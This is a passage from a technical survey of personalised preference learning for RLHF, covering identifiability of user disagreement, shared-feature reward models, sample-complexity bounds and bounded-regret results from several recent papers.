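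Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose distributional preference learning, a way to detect disagreement. It gives each response a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single score. In one version the distribution is normal, and the predicted chance that A beats B is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution exceeds one from B's. They tried it on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged helpfulness in half the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half. The responses explained 89% of the variation in reward on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but 53% when the model trained on both without labels for which criterion the annotators used.

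The distributions can also make a reward model more cautious. On prompts designed to extract harmful answers, a standard pooled model gave the harmful answer the higher score 25% of the time. A second version of the method, which scored each response using a value near the bottom of its distribution, did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

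To go beyond the choice rates, this method assumes that the rewards of A and B are independent draws. Shared tastes break that assumption too. The method also treats careless choices as hidden context, so a wide distribution need not mean that users have different lasting preferences. Even when they do, the method cannot identify which user wants which response.

### Indifference and division look the same

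Suppose two groups of cooks choose between a long and a short risotto recipe. In one group, everybody is indifferent and picks at random. In the other, half the cooks always pick the long recipe and half always pick the short one. If each choice comes from a different anonymous cook, both groups' choices look like a series of fair coin flips. The choices therefore can't show whether either recipe would suit everyone or whether any single recipe would disappoint half the group.

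Asking each cook the same question twice separates the two cases. Indifferent cooks repeat their first answer half the time, while cooks with firm preferences always repeat it. The system must link each cook's two answers, but it doesn't need the cook's name, and a name wouldn't help if each cook answered only once.

Asking about many different recipes doesn't solve the problem if each user makes only one choice, as Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Each user's weight vector θ comes from a population distribution f, and the aim is to recover f from infinitely many users.

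Suppose that half the users have weights θ and half have −θ. For a pair whose feature vectors differ by x, the choice rate is

½σ(θ·x) + ½σ(−θ·x) = ½,

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). This holds for every pair and every θ, so the choices look the same whether the two camps have strong preferences, weak ones or none.

The same cancellation affects populations that are not evenly divided. If 60% of users have weights θ and 40% have −θ, every choice rate is the same as in a population where 20% have weights θ and 80% are indifferent. A personalised system should serve two large groups with opposite preferences in the first population, but only one small group in the second has any preference to serve.

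### Why a third response helps

Chidambaram and colleagues propose showing each user three responses instead of two and asking for their favourite. The Bradley-Terry model extends to three responses by making the probability of choosing each one proportional to e^reward. Suppose recipes have a single feature, length, which is 1 for a long recipe, 0 for a medium one and −1 for a short one. Half the cooks give length a weight of 3, and the other half give it a weight of −3.

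| Population | Picks long | Picks medium | Picks short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody is indifferent | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Half want long, half want short | 47.6% | 4.7% | 47.6% |

In both populations, users would split 50/50 between any two of these recipes. Offering all three at once would reveal the division, because almost nobody in the divided population would pick the medium recipe.

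A series expansion shows why two responses are not enough. For a small reward difference z, the probability of a choice between two responses is

σ(z) = 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48 + …,

which contains only odd powers of z. Averaging over users gives information about the averages of z and z³, but never about the average of z², which measures how widely preferences vary. If a third response has the same reward as the second, the probability of picking the first becomes

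e^z / (e^z + 2) = 1/3 + 2z/9 + z²/27 + …,

and the z² term no longer disappears.

The formal result is a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues, which Chidambaram and colleagues restate for RLHF. With infinitely many users and one choice from each, the data determine f if four conditions hold in addition to the assumptions about rewards and choices.

1. Very large weights must be rare enough. If m_k is the average of the k-th power of the length of θ, every m_k must be finite and the sum of m_k^(−1/k) over k must be infinite. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy this, but a log-normal distribution of lengths does not.
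2. The feature vector of each response must be able to take any value in some open region around zero.
3. Users' weights must be independent of the features of the responses they see.
4. Each question must offer at least three responses.

The second condition can hold only approximately for language models, because text is discrete and has thousands of features. The third is reasonable when researchers assign prompts at random, but it would probably fail in everyday use, where what users see depends on their preferences. For example, cooks who dislike long recipes tend to ask for quick ones.

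The theorem recovers only the distribution of weights in the population, not the weights of any one user, who has made just a single choice. A system could use f as a starting point for a new user, but it would still need that user's own answers. The theorem also gives no sample complexity, so we don't know how many users would be enough.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users and an algorithm called EM-DPO, which assumes that users belong to a fixed number of types. It starts with one copy of the language model per type. It then estimates how likely each user is to belong to each type, based on how well each copy fits that user's choices. It retrains every copy on all the choices, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps.

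The simulation had three personalities, and the second had exactly the opposite weights to the first. Each user made one choice among phrases from a personality test. The percentages below show how often the best copy for each personality predicted preferences correctly.

| Method | First personality (30% of users) | Its opposite (30%) | Third personality (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
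| EM-DPO, two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Adding a third phrase to each choice improved the predictions for the two opposed personalities, as the theory suggests, but they remained far worse than was possible with known types. Predictions for the third personality got slightly worse. A choice among three phrases also carries more information than a choice between two, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to identifiability.

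*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming known features. In its model, each item on a fixed list has a random reward, and the rewards jointly follow a normal distribution. The correlations matter for personalisation because, if the rewards of a short risotto recipe and a short curry recipe are strongly correlated, a user who picks one will probably like the other.

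Pairs cannot reveal these correlations because there are more unknowns than choice rates. With three items, the means and correlations contain four unknown numbers after fixing the arbitrary constant and scale, but there are only three pairwise choice rates. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for any list of three or more items, infinitely many distributions fit the same pairwise data, but choices of the best of three determine the distribution. They also give an efficient estimator with near-optimal accuracy, which the theorem of Fox and colleagues does not include. However, the list is fixed, and a language model keeps writing new responses that are not on it.

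### Three quantities behind a disagreement

A third response does not deal with people who have no preference and answer only because the interface requires it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) includes these people in a model that does not depend on Bradley-Terry or any other reward model.

They consider one question at a time. Each user has a stable type, and users of a given type may prefer A (+1), prefer B (−1) or have no strict preference (0). The 0 covers ties, refusals and responses that the user cannot compare. Let m be the average answer for a type.

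| Quantity | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| μ | The average of m over users | The share who prefer A minus the share who prefer B |
| τ | The variance of m across users | Lasting disagreement between users |
| α | The overall probability of a 0 | How often users have no strict preference |

When the interface forces a choice, the model replaces each 0 with a fair coin flip. A random user then picks A with probability (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous choices identify μ. They leave τ and α open within the limits

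α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²,

and Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits is possible. If 70% of users pick A, for instance, μ is 0.4. Then τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84, and α anything from 0 to 0.6, as long as they add up to no more than 0.84.

If anonymous choices split evenly, μ is 0 and a system cannot tell which of three extreme explanations is true. Perhaps everybody is choosing at random between responses they like about equally often (τ = 0, α = 0), users belong to two groups with firm, opposite preferences (τ = 1, α = 0), or nobody has a preference to express (τ = 0, α = 1). If the system knew which, it might average out the noise in the first case, personalise in the second and ask for more information in the third.

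Asking the same user twice identifies τ, which equals the covariance between the two answers. A simpler way to calculate τ is to subtract the rate at which a user disagrees with their own earlier answer from the rate at which two different users disagree, then double the result.

In the example with 70% of users at +1 and 30% at −4, two different users disagree 50% of the time. A single user asked the same comparison twice gives different answers 29% of the time, so τ is about 0.43. In the uniform population with the same choice rate, both figures are 50% and τ is zero.

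Repeated answers also show how much a system could gain by knowing its users. A system that knew each user's choice probabilities could predict choices correctly at least as often as users give the same answer when asked again. In this example, users repeat their answers 71% of the time, and the system would be right 81% of the time, compared with 52% for a system that predicts the same choice for everybody.

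Letting users say that they have no preference identifies α. Identifying all three quantities takes both repeated questions and this extra option.

The amount of data needed can be large. Saravanan and colleagues consider a system that uses thresholds for τ and α to choose between averaging, personalising and asking for more information. If both quantities are at least 0.1 from their thresholds, the theorem's worst-case bound for choosing correctly on one question with 95% probability is about 61,000 ordinary choices, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 answers with the extra option. In a simulation with 512 ordinary choices per question, the system made reliable decisions with at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with the extra option. But all of the paper's tests used artificial data built to satisfy the theory.

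The model assumes that a user's two answers are independent once we know the user's type, but people may remember their first answer and repeat it. If everyone were indifferent and half of them repeated their first answer, the estimate of τ would be 0.5 instead of 0. Asking again after a delay, or with the responses in a different order, might reduce this problem.

The assumption that undecided users flip a fair coin is also optimistic. If they tend to pick the longer response, even μ no longer measures preferences correctly. A high τ doesn't prove that users want different things either, since two people who interpret the instructions differently will also disagree consistently.

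### What it takes to learn about individuals

Each way of adding information to pooled binary choices has its own cost.

| Remedy | What it makes possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Link answers from the same user | Learning one user's preferences across questions | Several answers per user, and a stored record of them |
| Repeat questions | Separating lasting disagreement from noise | Fewer new questions, and possible errors from memory |
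| Offer three responses | Recovering the distribution of preferences in a population | More reading per answer, and reliance on a choice model |
| Allow "no preference" | Measuring how often users have none | Fewer answers that express a preference |
| Assume structure | Using one answer to predict others | Errors that more data cannot fix if the structure is wrong |

Repeated questions reveal more if we assume that the population contains exactly two camps. The unknowns for one question are then the size of one camp and the choice rate of each, and three answers per user are enough to determine them. The Bradley-Terry model converts the choice rates into reward differences. If both camps have the same temperature, we can also find the average reward.

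If answers aren't linked to users, assuming structure in the rewards is not generally enough to learn each user's reward function. The example with weights θ and −θ shows this, even though it assumes known features, linear rewards and only two types of user. A stronger assumption, such as the non-negative weights that Shen and colleagues require, would rule that example out.

Chidambaram and colleagues note that linked answers are enough in principle, even without much structure, but each user would have to answer at least as many different questions as there are features.

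Practical methods therefore link each user's answers and make assumptions about what users share. EM-DPO assumes a small number of user types. Park and colleagues assume common features with a separate weight vector for each user. Other methods learn a short numerical code for each user from several of that user's choices.

A second test by Chidambaram and colleagues gives some idea of how much types alone can help. They simulated 1,500 users from four countries, based on national opinion polls, and linked 32 answers from each. EM-DPO predicted preferences better than a single model for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but worse for Indonesia (71.5% against 73.2%) and Mexico (74.7% against 75.4%). It gave larger reward differences between chosen and rejected answers for all four countries, but that can simply mean its predictions were more confident.

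EM-DPO also lacks an end-to-end guarantee. The theorem about three responses concerns what unlimited data could determine and doesn't guarantee that EM-DPO will find it. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm's results depend on its starting point and may not be the best fit, and that real preferences probably vary continuously instead of falling into a few types.

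## Shared features with one weight vector per user: the theorem of Park and colleagues

A few dozen answers from one user cannot determine thousands of weights, even when the system knows which answers came from that user. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proved one of the first guarantees for learning a short list of features from all users' answers, so that the system has to estimate only a few weights for each user.

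### The model and the joint fit

A pre-trained language model turns each prompt-response pair into a vector φ of d numbers. A function ψ turns φ into k features shared by all users, where k is much smaller than d. User i's reward is θᵢ·ψ(φ), where θᵢ is that user's weight vector. The vector φ is known, but the system has to learn ψ and the weight vectors.

In the simplest version, ψ is linear, so each shared feature is a weighted sum of the raw ones. Suppose there are 4,096 raw features and 1,000 users, and 10 shared features are enough. Fitting each user separately takes 4,096 × 1,000 weights, or about 4.1 million. The shared version takes 4,096 × 10 weights for the features and 10 × 1,000 for the users, or about 51,000. That is about 51 per user instead of 4,096, and the figure falls towards 10 as more users join.

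Each of the N users makes n comparisons, and the algorithm has three steps.

1. Find the ψ and the N weight vectors that together maximise the likelihood of all the users' choices.
2. Form the set of reward functions that stay close to the fitted ones on the pairs that each user compared.
3. For each user, choose a policy pessimistically over this set, as Zhu and colleagues do.

For a new user, the system keeps the learned ψ fixed, fits only the k weights to that user's choices, and then picks a policy pessimistically as before.

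The guarantee assumes that step 1 finds the exact maximum, but Park and colleagues do not show how to compute it. If ψ were known, fitting the weights would be ordinary logistic regression. Learning both is harder because the reward multiplies one unknown by another. Take a single raw feature x, with ψ = ωx and one user with weight θ. Setting ω = θ = 1 gives the same rewards as ω = θ = −1, but halfway between them ω = θ = 0, and the model gives each option in every pair a probability of 1/2. The likelihood can therefore have two equally high peaks with a dip between them. With many features, a search could also stop somewhere worse. The newcomer's fit doesn't have this problem, because ψ no longer changes.

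### Four assumptions

1. **Realisability.** Every user's true reward is a weighted sum of the same k features, and the family of functions that the system searches contains the true ψ.
2. **Diversity.** The users' weight vectors together cover all k feature directions, and none of those directions gets too little weight.
3. **Uniqueness.** If two versions of ψ can give a diverse group of users nearly the same rewards on average, then the two versions are nearly the same after a rotation. (Rotating the features and the weights together never changes a reward.)
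4. **Uniform concentrability.** In each user's comparisons, the features vary about as much as they do in the distribution that the comparisons came from. The match must be within 10% in every direction, for every candidate ψ at once.

Park and colleagues prove uniqueness for linear features, provided that the feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and that the raw features vary in every direction. The uniqueness assumption fails for an ordinary neural network, because doubling every shared feature and halving every weight leaves all rewards unchanged, but no rotation makes a vector twice as long. Fixing the scale and angles of the features would remove this objection. The assumption would still be strong, because two versions of ψ that agree on average would have to agree on every possible response, including kinds that nobody had compared.

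Uniform concentrability is the most awkward assumption for personalisation, because with linear features it requires n, the number of comparisons per user, to be at least d, the number of raw features. If a user makes fewer than d comparisons, there is some direction in which the comparisons do not vary, and one of the candidate versions of ψ uses that direction. For that candidate, the variation in the data is zero although the true variation is positive. Park and colleagues put the requirement at about d, up to logarithmic factors. So with 4,096 raw features, the theorem for linear features doesn't apply to users with 50 comparisons each, or even 4,000.

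A new user's comparisons are not used to choose ψ, so a number of comparisons closer to k might be enough for them. But the paper contains no separate proof for new users, only a remark that the same argument works.

### Why the users must differ

The three risotto recipes from the first section show what can go wrong without diversity. Recipe A has detail and no jokes, B has neither, and C has both. Suppose no training user cares about jokes, and the system learns the features "detail" and "photos" instead of "detail" and "jokes". None of the three recipes has photos, so A and C have the same learned features. This doesn't harm the training users, since A and C are worth the same to them.

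Then a new user arrives with weights of 1 for detail and −2 for jokes, so A, B and C are worth 1, 0 and −1 to them. They compare A with B and C with B equally often, picking A over B 73% of the time and C over B 27%. The model has to predict the same rate for both pairs, so the best fit is 50%. However many comparisons the user makes, the fitted weight on detail stays near zero, as it would for someone with no preferences.

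Diversity is also a matter of degree. The joint fit keeps the squared error in reward differences, averaged over the training users, below some limit ε. If the learned version of the jokes feature is off by e, a user with weight w on jokes has a squared error of w²e², so e² can be as large as ε divided by the average of w². Assumption 2 requires the average squared weight in every direction to be at least a constant times 1/k, which limits e² to about kε. If only one user in 1,000 cares about jokes, with a weight of 1, e² can be as large as 1,000ε. An error of that size would have little effect on the training users as a group but a large effect on a new user who hates jokes.

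In an appendix, Park and colleagues show that if realisability is the only assumption, the average loss across the training users still shrinks as more of them join. Their bound for any particular user does not shrink, because most of the error could fall on that one person. With linear features, this bound grows with the number of users. Pooling can therefore work well on average but poorly for someone with unusual tastes.

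### A pooled term and a personal term

Theorem 3.1 limits the suboptimality of every training user's policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ each user loses at most a constant times

Cᵢ · √( k·log(𝒩/δ) / (η⁴Nn) + (k + log(N/δ)) / (η²n) ).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N, n | The number of users and the number of comparisons from each |
| k | The number of shared features |
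| Cᵢ | The coverage coefficient for user i |
| η | 1/(2 + exp(−2R) + exp(2R)), where all rewards lie between −R and R |
| 𝒩 | A measure of the size of the family of reward functions, roughly the number that differ noticeably at a precision of 1/(Nn) |

The theorem also has a term λB², like the result of Zhu and colleagues, but here λ can be any positive number, so the term can be negligible. The fourth power of η comes from a constant κ. The paper states that κ equals η under the Bradley-Terry model, but by the paper's definition κ is 1/η.

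The term with Nn in its denominator, the pooled term, represents the error from learning ψ from everyone's comparisons. The other, the personal term, represents the error from estimating one user's k weights, and only that user's own comparisons reduce it. For example, the system can learn from a million other users that jokes matter, but not whether this user likes them.

Theorem 3.2 gives the same bound for a new user, except that log(1/δ) replaces log(N/δ) in the personal term because the result covers one person instead of N. The new user's reward must be a weighted sum of the same features.

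The proof starts by noting that the fitted rewards cannot explain the choices much better than the true rewards unless the family is very large. This limits the average error across users. Diversity and uniqueness turn that into a limit on the error in ψ, and this step introduces the factor k in the pooled term. With ψ nearly right, each user's fit is close to the one-user problem with k features instead of d. Pessimism and coverage then convert the remaining error into a limit on the user's loss, as before.

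The pooled term doesn't go to zero as users join, however. For linear features, log 𝒩 is roughly proportional to dk + Nk, the parameter count from earlier. Dividing by Nn gives

dk/(Nn) + k/n.

Adding users reduces the term dk/(Nn) but not the term k/n, because each new user adds k weights to estimate. The factor k from diversity turns k/n into a term of size k²/n, which remains however many users there are.

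Theorem 3.3 gives a lower bound of a constant times Λ√(k/n), where Λ is the largest coverage coefficient allowed. So the two bounds differ by a factor of at least √k, which Park and colleagues acknowledge for linear features. They describe their algorithm as near-optimal for more general features because log 𝒩 can be small. But N separate weight vectors make log 𝒩 grow with Nk whatever form ψ takes, so the gap should remain for these features too.

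### How many comparisons the bounds imply

To get a number out of these formulas, let R = 1 and δ = 0.05, keep 10 shared features and 1,000 users, and set the coverage coefficient and all unspecified constants to 1. Then 1/η² is about 91 and log(N/δ) is about 9.9, so the personal term is

91 × (10 + 9.9) / n ≈ 1,805/n.

For a loss of 0.1 this has to equal 0.01, which takes about 180,000 comparisons per user. The lower bound gives √(10/n) = 0.1, or 1,000 comparisons. (Theorem 3.3 strictly requires Λ to be at least 2. A coverage coefficient of 2 would multiply both figures by four.)

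| Calculation | Comparisons per user for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Lower bound | 1,000 |
| Personal term, new user | 118,000 |
| Personal term, training user | 180,000 |
| Separate fit of 4,096 weights, from the bound of Zhu and colleagues | 37 million |
| Pooled term, linear features | 14 billion |

These figures are not forecasts, because the constants could be far from 1 and the upper bound must hold even for the least favourable users that the assumptions allow. Doubling the constant in front of the bound quadruples the number of comparisons. The personal term is 180 times the lower bound. The range of the rewards contributes a factor of about 91, and covering 1,000 users at once contributes a factor of 2. The standard large-sample calculation mentioned earlier would reduce the factor of 91 to about 9.5 and the personal term to 19,000 comparisons.

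The lower bound isn't a minimum for every user either, because it reuses the worst-case construction of Zhu and colleagues. A user with clear preferences could need far fewer than 1,000 comparisons. The construction also assumes the shared features are known, so it cannot show whether learning them necessarily requires more comparisons.

The figure for the pooled term probably reflects a loose proof more than a real need for data, since the proof applies the worst-case factor for the range of rewards twice. With that figure, though, the theorem cannot show that sharing beats separate fits at this size. Its main contribution is to show how the number of comparisons needed changes with the size of the problem. Separate fits need a number of comparisons per user that grows in proportion to d, whereas with sharing, the part of the bound that depends on d shrinks as more users join.

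The bound is uninformative when a user has made only a few dozen comparisons. At n = 50 the personal term alone allows a loss of 6.0, but no policy can lose more than 2 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The term doesn't fall below 2 until the user has made about 450 comparisons. Even then, uniform concentrability would rule out linear features of this size.

### Clusters instead of individuals

Fine-tuning a language model for every user may be impractical, so Park and colleagues also propose dividing users into K clusters and fine-tuning one model for each. Their algorithm takes ψ from the joint fit, then searches for the K weight vectors that maximise the likelihood of all users' choices, assigning each user to the vector that makes their choices most likely. EM-DPO, by contrast, lets a user belong partly to several types.

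Choosing K trades bias against variance. With one cluster, cooks who want short recipes have to share a model with cooks who want long ones, and more data will not fix that. With many clusters, each model suits its users better, but there are more weights to estimate and more ways to put a user in the wrong cluster.

Theorem 3.4 expresses this trade-off in a bound on the average loss per user. Apart from terms for the cost of learning ψ, the bound is a constant times

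(1/η) · ( (kK·log(n/k) + log(2K/δ)) / n + D² )^(1/4).

Here D measures how poorly the clusters fit their members. A user's misfit is the largest difference, over all reward functions in the family, between the average log-likelihood of that user's comparisons and that of their cluster's combined comparisons. D is the average misfit over users. Adding clusters should reduce D but raises the term containing K.

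The bound shrinks slowly because of the fourth root. If D were zero, halving the bound would take roughly 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many in Theorem 3.1. With two clusters, 10 features, 5,373 comparisons per user, and R and the constants set to 1, the variance part alone is 3.8, which again exceeds the largest possible loss.

The bound also leaves out the main advantage of clustering, which is that 500 similar users could pool their comparisons to estimate one weight vector. As stated, its variance part depends on the number of comparisons per user, not per cluster, so a larger cluster doesn't improve the bound.

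Clustering also needs a stronger coverage condition. The comparisons must cover every policy well, not only the best one, because the algorithm uses no pessimism. Park and colleagues say that a pessimistic version would have to allow for every possible assignment of users to clusters. They also describe a practical algorithm, ClusterDPO, which repeatedly draws a few random users, assigns each to the model that best fits their choices, and updates the models. ClusterDPO is not guaranteed to find the best clusters.

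### A test with five annotators

Park and colleagues tested their methods on a public dataset in which annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. They chose the five annotators with the most comparisons and used 5,373 comparisons from each for training and 1,238 for validation. They based the reward models on two language models, GPT-J 6B and LLaMA 3 8B.

For LLaMA 3 8B, both the personal models and a version with two clusters predicted choices better than a single reward model for everybody (p < 0.006). These versions froze the first 70% of the network's layers. Personal models that froze the whole network and trained only a final layer did worse, so pre-trained features alone were not enough here.

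These results support the idea of personal reward models more than the theorem. The weight vectors of five users span at most five directions, so diversity could hold only with five shared features or fewer. The researchers left out pessimism because of the computation it required. They measured the accuracy of predicted choices, not the quality of the responses users would receive. The experiment did not include a new user with a few dozen comparisons.

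### A guarantee for one policy serving everybody

Shared features can also help a system that gives everybody the same response. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) assume linear shared features with separate weights for each "party", which may be a person or a group. Their algorithm fits all the parties jointly but returns a single policy. Learning one policy from several parties' preferences is often called multi-party RLHF.

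In their example, half the population values responses A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Anonymous choices split evenly on every pair, but if each choice is labelled with the half it came from, a system can find that B gives everybody 0.5. A personalised system would give A to the first half and C to the second, and everybody would get 1. "Suboptimality" therefore has a different meaning in the two theorems. Giving everybody B has zero loss compared with the best compromise, even though each user gets half the value that personalisation could provide.

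A single policy also needs a rule for weighing the parties against each other. Zhong and colleagues consider the average reward, the reward of the worst-off party, and Nash welfare, which is the geometric mean of the parties' rewards. Nash welfare requires positive rewards, so they add a constant to every reward. The comparisons cannot determine this constant, which makes no difference to a personalised system but can change which single policy has the higher Nash welfare. Suppose one policy gives two parties rewards of 1 and 6, while another gives both parties 3. The second policy has higher Nash welfare, because 3 × 3 is more than 1 × 6. If we add 10 to every reward, the first policy has higher Nash welfare, because 11 × 16 is more than 13 × 13.

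For all three rules, the loss is at most a constant times

C* · √( (k² + dk²·log(d)/N + log(N/δ)) / n ),

where N is now the number of parties and C* is the coverage coefficient of the party whose comparisons cover the best policy worst. One poorly covered party can therefore weaken the guarantee for everyone, whereas each user's bound in Theorem 3.1 contains only their own coefficient. The k² leaves a gap of √k to the lower bound here too.

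With 10 shared features, 4,096 raw features and 1,000 parties, the numerator is about 3,500, compared with about 4,100 for a separate fit, so sharing barely improves the bound. With 100,000 parties, the numerator falls to about 150. But the theorem also requires n to be much larger than d, which might be realistic for an organisation with many annotators but not for one person.

Zhong and colleagues simulated 24 parties in three groups with different preferences, with 24 raw features and three shared ones. They varied n from 150 to 3,000 and ran 100 repetitions at each size. The joint fit had a lower loss in Nash welfare than separate fits throughout this range. Pooled reward models still had a substantial loss even with the most data, because one reward function could not represent all three groups.

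They also extend the approach to preferences that run in cycles, which no reward function can represent. The goal in this case is a randomised policy that no other policy beats when every party's preferences count equally. Their result for this case assumes a finite list of prompts and responses, so it does not directly cover a language model that writes new text.

When everybody gets the same policy, people can gain by misreporting their preferences, as with the Borda count. In an example from Park and colleagues, annotators divide 100% between two answers according to how much they like each. One annotator's true split is 60/40, and everybody else's is 20/80. The system takes each answer's lowest percentage and rescales the two to add up to 100%, which gives 33/67. If the first annotator reports 87/13 instead, the result becomes 60/40, which is the split they wanted. Park and colleagues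 propose charging annotators for the harm their reports do to others, which makes honesty the best strategy. A user with a personal model has much less reason to lie, since their answers mainly affect the responses they receive.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* assumes honest answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead takes medians of the annotators' fitted weights, which makes honesty approximately the best strategy. When the annotators are honest, its bound on the loss is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as more annotators take part. The second shrinks as each annotator makes more comparisons, but grows in proportion to the number of annotators.

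## Bounded regret from diverse users: Kang's 2026 result

In the theorems of Zhu and colleagues and of Park and colleagues, halving a user's loss takes about four times as many comparisons. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, a paper from May 2026, Enoch Hyunwook Kang claims a much faster rate for users who share features but have separate weight vectors. If the users are diverse enough, the total regret of a simple online algorithm stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. A system that learns from comparisons collected in advance needs a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε) to bring the expected loss to ε, so each halving of the loss takes the same number of extra comparisons.

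According to the paper, without enough diversity, every learner in a broad class has regret that grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. Kang therefore calls diversity both necessary and sufficient for bounded regret. Diversity is sufficient under the paper's strong assumptions, but those assumptions already guarantee diversity, so the necessity claim applies to no cases.

### The algorithm and its regret

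The algorithm repeats five steps.

1. A random user from a fixed, finite group arrives with a random prompt.
2. The system draws two or more responses from its current policy for that user.
3. The user picks a favourite.
4. The system refits the shared features and all the weight vectors by maximum likelihood, using every choice so far.
5. For each user, it sets the probability of response a in proportion to π₀(a)·exp(η·r̂(a)).

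Here π₀ is the reference policy (the language model before alignment), r̂ is the user's fitted reward, and η controls how much weight the policy gives to high fitted rewards. The policy maximises fitted reward minus the usual drift penalty, with η = 1/λ.

The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it acts on its current reward estimate without adjusting for uncertainty. It can do this because its policy stays random. If fitted rewards lie between −B and B, every response remains at least e^(−2ηB) times as likely as under the reference policy, so the algorithm keeps collecting information about all of them.

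The theorem bounds what Kang calls temperature-zero regret, which counts the loss from the response that the fitted reward ranks highest, not from the responses users saw. It therefore leaves out the loss caused by this randomness. Suppose the reference policy gives two equally likely responses, worth 1 and 0, and η is 1. Even after learning the rewards perfectly, the system draws the worse response 27% of the time. After 10,000 rounds, the average regret defined in the first section would reach about 2,700, while temperature-zero regret would have stopped growing long before. Temperature-zero regret suits a system that will eventually serve only its top-ranked response.

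### Compactness and a uniform reward gap

Two conditions apply to the set of candidate models that the system searches, which must include the true one. Condition C1 is compactness, which in practice means that the parameters are bounded, the set includes its limits, and a small change in the parameters changes the rewards only slightly. Many standard models meet this condition, including neural networks with bounded weights and continuous activations.

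Condition C2, a uniform reward gap, is much more demanding. It requires some Δ > 0 such that, in every candidate model and for essentially every user and prompt, the best response's reward exceeds every other response's by at least Δ. Suppose a recipe can be long or short, and a single weight measures how much a cook values length. Moving the weight gradually from 3 to −3 takes it through zero, where the recipes tie, so the candidate set must exclude a band of weights around zero to satisfy C2.

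The same thing happens with more features. Two models whose rewards differ by less than Δ/2 everywhere must lead to the same recommendations. So if we can move gradually from one model to another without leaving the set, those two must also lead to the same recommendations. The set of all weight vectors up to a given length always violates C2, because it contains the zero vector, which makes every response equally good.

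Language models add another difficulty because they can write two answers that differ only by a comma. Kang defends C2 as a modelling convention that merges differences in quality too small for users to notice. Luo and colleagues use a milder condition that only limits how many prompts have a small gap.

### Why a gap changes the rate

Faster rates are consistent with the square-root results. The table shows the expected loss when a user compares the same two responses n times and a system picks whichever wins more often. It covers a true gap of 0.5 and the gap that maximizes the loss for each n.

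| Comparisons | Expected loss, gap of 0.5 | Expected loss, worst gap | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.034 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.017 | 0.075 |

With a fixed gap, the loss is zero once every fitted reward is within half the gap of the truth. Only a larger error can cause a loss, and the chance of one falls exponentially with n. But the worst-case gap shrinks as n grows, so the loss in that column falls only as 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues built their lower bound from problems with shrinking gaps like these.

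Square-root bounds remain common. For comparisons of whole sequences of actions, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has a bound proportional to √(C/n), where C is a coverage coefficient. Regret, the total loss over T rounds, grows as √T if the loss in each round shrinks as 1/√n, but stays bounded however large T is if the loss shrinks exponentially.

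Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, proved both kinds of rate for a single algorithm, RL-LOW. They assume one user, known features, and a finite list of prompts and responses in which each prompt has a unique best response. RL-LOW converts the win rate for each compared pair into log-odds, which estimate the difference in reward. It then combines these estimates to rank pairs the user never compared.

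In the earlier example of three recipes, the beginner picks A over B 73% of the time and C over B 27% of the time, so the log-odds are 1 and −1. The feature difference between A and C equals the difference between A and B minus the difference between C and B. The system therefore estimates the log-odds of A over C as 1 − (−1) = 2, which is correct. When several combinations of comparisons would work, RL-LOW chooses the one with the smallest estimated variance.

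The expected loss of RL-LOW falls exponentially in n/H, where H measures difficulty based on the user's reward gaps. Chen and Tan show that no algorithm can improve the exponent by more than a constant factor. If the gaps may be arbitrarily small, the algorithm's guarantee is of order 1/√n.

Their result also requires the feature difference between any two responses to the same prompt to be a combination of the feature differences between pairs the user has compared. A new user who has compared only A with B does not meet this condition. Chen and Tan prove that when the condition fails, no algorithm's loss can shrink to zero for every possible user.

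The closest precedent is an earlier paper, *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, in which Kang (2026) proved bounded regret and the log(1/ε) rate for a single reward function under versions of C1 and C2, without mentioning diversity. By contrast, the regret bound in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds and contains a factor of e^(2η). That bound is for a harder task, matching the entire random policy that is ideal under the drift penalty. Even when a reward model ranks the best response first, the probabilities of the other responses may still need adjusting.

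Kang tested the offline result on artificial data with six possible responses, using up to 1,000 comparisons and 200 repetitions. An exponential curve fitted the falling loss better than a curve proportional to 1/n (R² of 0.875 against 0.656, on a log scale). Kang acknowledges that C2 failed because the fitted family included a model that makes all responses tie, even though the true rewards had a gap of at least 0.27.

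The proof of the exponential rate still works if the true rewards have a gap but other candidate models do not, though its constants then depend on the true rewards. This may be why the simulation followed the predicted pattern anyway.

### From diversity to bounded regret

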